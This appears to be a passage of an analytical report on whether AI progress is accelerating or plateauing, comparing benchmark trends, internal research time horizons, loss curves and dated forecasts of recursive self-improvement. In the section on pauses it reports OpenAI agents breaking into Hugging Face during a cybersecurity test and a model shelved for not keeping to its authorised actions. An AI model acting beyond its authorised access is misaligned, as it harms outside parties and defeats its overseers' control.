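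Much of Naam's case concerns the difference between benchmarks and real research. Without help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon on such work averaged roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and was about the same in July. Naam contrasts this with the four hours that benchmark scores would predict for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long.

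The tasks differ, as he acknowledges, so the 16-fold gap may reflect the benchmarks more than the pace of progress. The flat trend is stronger evidence for his view, because it covers months in which benchmark scores kept rising. But AI doesn't have to work alone to speed up research. An Anthropic chart that Naam cites shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research tasks and completing none autonomously. METR also heard from staff that most of the speed-up comes from AI assistance. OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence against an imminent loop that runs without people than against the doubling METR measured with people still in charge.

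Even if AI does speed up AI research, the gains could be limited to a narrow set of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. Code optimisations are easy to check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so AI could get better at producing them without improving as quickly at work that calls for judgement. METR warns that the acceleration it estimated for well-specified tasks may not extend to messier ones.

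### The fast forecast

The AI Futures Project expects the loop to run away. Its model combines labour and compute much as Redwood's formula does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May, Benjamin Todd put the true gain in researchers' productivity at about 1.6-fold, following an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a similar one from the AI Futures team. This would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd wrote that with the median parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, the model takes about two more years to get from there to takeoff, around May 2028.

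If METR's estimate for October is right, the speed-up from AI grew from a factor of 1.2 to about 1.6 in five months. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The newsletter's simple extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. It also quotes a less extreme projection by Todd, based on Anthropic's automation data, that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year.

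These projections assume that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones. AI took over coding first, where results are easy to check, and choosing which experiments to run may be much harder to automate. Takeoff also requires a loop strength above 1 after automation, which depends on diminishing returns and the supply of compute. A company could therefore automate most of its research on Todd's schedule and still end up with growth that is faster but only exponential.

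### One developer and the field

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

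Another possible explanation, which Todd suggested in May, is that some of Anthropic's rapid progress was catching up, since the company had been behind on the general capability index. He also thought that Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't repeat with every model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same jump, suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the model to its internal benchmarks. METR's later finding weakens the compute explanation for the period as a whole, but tuning and catching up remain possible.

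Epoch's index for the whole field shows no acceleration like Anthropic's. This is consistent with Anthropic only catching up, but also with a feedback loop that is strongest inside the companies with the best unreleased models, because Epoch can score a model only after its developer makes it available.

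## What would show a plateau

A public index can miss the start of a slowdown, just as it can miss an acceleration inside one company. Earlier signs might appear in training losses, reinforcement-learning curves, spending or success rates on real work, but each of these can also worsen for reasons unrelated to a plateau.

### Slower growth on tests with room to spare

The most direct sign of a plateau would be slower improvement on tests that the best models are far from passing. Analysts should measure that improvement in log-odds or ECI points rather than percentages.

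If growth in the best ECI score halved from 14 points a year to 7, new record models would fall another 7 points below the old trend line each year. How soon the slowdown became visible would depend on how much record models usually scatter around the line. A line rising 14 points a year from o1's score of 142.3 reaches 151.6 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and 166.8 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Three models are too few to measure the scatter, so the table uses assumed values of 2 or 3 points. A shortfall counts as visible once it is twice the scatter.

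| New growth rate (points a year) | Shortfall added each year | Months until visible, scatter of 2 | Months until visible, scatter of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 21 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 3.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 7 |

In practice it would take longer, because a new record model has to come out and Epoch has to test it. One low score isn't enough either, since about 2% of models would fall that far below an unchanged line by chance. Measuring the new growth rate takes about a year. With a scatter of 2 points, five record models spread evenly over a year give a rate with a standard error of about 2.5 points a year, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 14 points a year to 7, but not to 10.5.

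The best score also stays flat between releases while the trend line keeps rising. After three months without a new record, it falls 3.5 points behind the line even if the pace of progress hasn't changed, so analysts should compare each model with the line only at its release date.

Switching between versions of an index can also make progress appear to slow. OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's public estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Moving from the first series to the second would show growth falling by 15%, even if the models were improving at the same rate.

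Time horizons are harder to use because estimates near the top of METR's task suite are noisy. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the doubling from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 in two months might have been a statistical artefact. A low estimate from the same suite would be equally weak evidence of a plateau. METR's November update should help because, according to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

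### Smaller gains from each tenfold increase in compute

Developers can test the returns to pretraining by fitting a scaling law to small models and predicting the loss of a large model trained the same way. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute should remove about 30% of the reducible loss. If a tenfold increase removed only 15%, and the next did no better, returns would have fallen. A single disappointing run could have other causes, such as poor data, too many passes through the same text or unstable training.

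Outsiders need both the loss and the training compute to run this test. They got the losses in late 2026, when OpenAI published them for its base models, including GPT-4.5. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main evaluation set. At those losses, the models typically give the correct next token probabilities of 37% and 40%. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce what OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called groundbreaking results in mathematics.

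Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the thezvi newsletter, points out that the loss on the published curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Capability kept rising during the flat stretch, when OpenAI was putting more of its effort into later stages of training, but someone who saw the curve in late 2025 might have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit. If the compute figures aren't known, a flat loss could mean that more compute had stopped helping, or that OpenAI was building cheaper models with the same loss.

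Part of the flat stretch may also come from how the loss is measured. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay flat while the model improves. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

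Microsoft has since tested one of its own models, MAI-2 Base, on the same data with the same tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing models from developers that use different tokenizers would require another unit, such as loss per byte of text.

### Reinforcement-learning ceilings that stop rising

A developer could test for a plateau in reinforcement learning by using the same recipe and problems with each new base model and fitting an S-curve to each run. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger base model raised the curve's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.71. An equal gain in log-odds would raise it to 0.79. If the next base model's ceiling were only 0.72, and the one after that did no better, stronger pretraining would no longer be raising the limit on those problems.

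Faulty problems could produce the same result. If a fifth of the answer keys were wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 0.8. Unstable training could also lower the ceiling. A difference of 0.02 or less would be within the noise. The same pattern would have to appear on other sets of problems before it was strong evidence about the field. The leading developers don't publish these curves, so outsiders would probably see only the slower rise in scores that followed.

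### Slowing inputs

Slower growth in compute could cause a plateau, but it isn't evidence that one has begun. The model by Whitfill and colleagues predicts that capability growth would slow if leading developers went from quadrupling their compute each year to doubling it, and stayed at that rate for a year or more. A single late data centre can leave a gap of several months in the compute figures, and training compute can also fall because a developer has moved chips to serving customers.

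Chip rental prices help show why growth has slowed. Todd argues that they should move towards the value of the work one more AI worker could do. By his figures, an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level workers. He thinks the price could rise towards $50 an hour if AI matched a human remote worker. If compute growth slowed while rental prices rose, developers would probably want more chips than they could get. If prices fell much faster than their usual 30% a year, buyers might be finding extra compute less useful, although a glut of new chips would also cause such a fall.

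Todd also watches revenue, because it is harder to game than a benchmark. Revenue at the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold. If Anthropic runs out of customers to win from OpenAI, total revenue growth could slow sharply even while the models keep improving at the same rate.

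### The GPT-5 false alarm

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, nine months after the first reports that scaling had hit a wall. Wildeford's *GPT-5* calls the model "a small step for intelligence" in its title. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had shocked people, but he considered most other releases since GPT-4 incremental.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was only 2 hours 18 minutes. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

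Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He took this as evidence that AI had not reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. But the data also fitted a single jump with o3 in April followed by a return to the older pace, and he expected horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. In a reply under the post at Redwood Research, he said that most of the change in his view came from the year as a whole rather than from GPT-5.

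Progress was then faster than Greenblatt expected. His forecast of 170-day doublings, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer suite, implied a horizon of about 7.5 hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month, which is a doubling every 104 days since GPT-5. The uncertainty interval for that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, so the result alone doesn't refute the forecast. By 8 May, when the forecast implied about 11 hours, METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had once thought possible by August 2025 arrived about six months after that date.

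Cotra had also expected slower progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best model's horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The best model had passed 15 hours by May.

GPT-5 was close to the existing trend, though it disappointed people who had expected more. Its ECI score was 1.6 points below the line drawn earlier, which is less than the smaller of the two assumed scatters. OpenAI also used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, so its score doesn't show what a larger run would achieve. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that OpenAI wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could.

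Some of Greenblatt's caution still looks reasonable. He thought returns might diminish if developers kept adding reinforcement learning to base models of the same quality, and that nobody had scaled it long enough to be confident. OpenAI's losses suggest its base models stayed at about the same quality until GPT-5.3. Some of the later progress may therefore have depended on better pretraining, which he had no particular reason to expect in August 2025. His probabilities for 2029 and 2033 can't be scored yet.

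### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence of slower progress as of late 2026 comes from companies' records of their own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% time horizon on this work with the horizon predicted from benchmarks. The OpenAI data come from a report the company published on 18 November, and the Google data come from the technical document for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

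Naam converts ECI scores to METR's scale to get the benchmark horizons. For the models in the companies' data, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on the index on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The *AI 2027* scenario's projections are more than 110 times too long for both companies. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

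Some of the gap exists because the 26.7 hours is a conversion, not a measurement. METR measured an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Even if that had doubled every four months, it would have been under four hours in September, which is nearly 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. The gap is large under either method, but its size depends heavily on how far one extends METR's scale.

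OpenAI reports that its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two rates gives rough time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

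Two rates aren't enough to test the shape of the curve, and the 80% horizons are far outside the range of the data, though they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam's finding is therefore better evidence of slow progress in reliability than of a plateau in everything the agents do.

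Naam responds to three objections in an addendum: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of other developers, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The conversion problem partly supports the first objection. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the whole gap, because the smaller ratios use benchmark estimates matched to the companies' own models. But Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so its agents may do better on real work.

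Impossible tasks could be much of the reason the 80% horizon is short. An agent may fail because it lacks access to a system, or because the researcher left out something it needed to know. If one task in seven is impossible, the agent has to complete 93% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, it can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. In the figures Naam used in September, OpenAI's models failed on 14% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes, but we can't tell from that rate how many failures came from impossible tasks and how many from careless mistakes. A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without slowing its growth, so impossible tasks explain the short horizon better than they explain the slow trend.

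The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. By broader category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

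If researchers delegated equal amounts of monitoring and inference code, the average success rate would be 52%. If they came to trust the agents more and inference code grew to 80% of the total, the average would fall to 36%, with no change in the agents. Changes in delegation can also raise the average. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement since March. OpenAI could settle this by testing each new model on the same stored sample of old tasks.

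In the METR update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues report weak results on judgement, which support a narrower version of Naam's argument. The judgement tasks are new, so they show how good the models are now but not how fast they are improving. If models made another year of large gains on checkable tasks and still designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful, the gap between their performance on benchmarks and on research would be widening.

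Other features of real work also need testing. Witkin's article in Transformer quotes METR as saying that none of its original tasks involved other agents, and that few required careful use of a limited resource or punished a single mistake. Repeated tests on tasks with these features would show which of them hold agents back, and whether that is changing.

### Pauses and unreleased models

Developers can also slow the public record of progress by choosing to pause work or hold back a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened its security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal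 safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A short pause in training, such as two weeks, would hardly be visible, because at 14 ECI points a year it amounts to about half a point. But if the leading developers held back finished models and released nothing better for six months, the public record would fall 7 points behind its trend, the same shortfall as a full year of growth at half the usual rate.

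Models released after the pause can show what happened. If they return to the old trend line, the developers had only delayed releases. If they follow a parallel line a few months late, the pause set training back by that much. Only a shallower line after training had fully resumed would suggest a plateau, and drawing that line would take at least two or three models.

Outsiders could detect a plateau sooner if developers published results by the date each model finished training instead of its release date. OpenAI's losses already provide some of this information. Zvi describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore doesn't indicate that its pretraining had stalled.

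Developers might one day agree to a plateau. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki has proposed that companies promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Under such an agreement, the loss of the best models could stay flat for a year or more, even though every developer knew how to lower it.

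### Dated forecasts

Several forecasters expect a slowdown soon. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and can no longer expand cheaply. Tenfold growth throughout 2027, on a suite with enough long tasks to measure it, would refute that prediction.

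In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work, Ord similarly expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The forecast has no end date, but ECI growth of 14 points a year or more through 2028 would be strong evidence against it. So would continued growth in time horizons while the AI's cost stayed a stable share of the human cost, since Ord argues that further gains will require much more spending per task.

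Marcus made a narrower, more easily checked prediction in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He expected Claude Mythos Preview to complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. A score above 20% would prove him wrong about that model. A lower score would support his view that success in software doesn't carry over to most jobs, but it wouldn't show that progress had slowed.

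The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a larger claim but doesn't attach a date to it. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He could be right even if models improve rapidly on benchmarks. Refuting his claim would take a system built mainly on a language model that matched people across most kinds of work, including unfamiliar work it had not been trained for.

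On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is more a description of the present than a dated prediction, but it implies that progress inside several companies should keep speeding up. The claim would look wrong if, by the end of 2027, their unreleased models were improving only as fast as models did in 2024, even though compute had kept growing and nobody had paused.

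Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", wording that makes the date hard to refute. The loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026, but the company attributes most of that to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation. If the loss fell no faster in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, despite much greater use of AI agents, the forecast would lose most of its support. Pachocki also expects new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

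OpenAI has set itself a firmer date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. In its September data, agents rarely did high-level planning. If people still had to choose nearly all the experiments and correct the agents' work on most long tasks in April 2028, OpenAI would have missed its target. One researcher the company interviewed in the autumn had "no confidence" that their ideas would stay better than the models' for long.

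The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible up to 2030, a range too wide for any single result to refute. Two years of ECI growth well below 14 points would make a slowdown much more likely than the other two, provided compute was still multiplying and developers weren't holding back releases.
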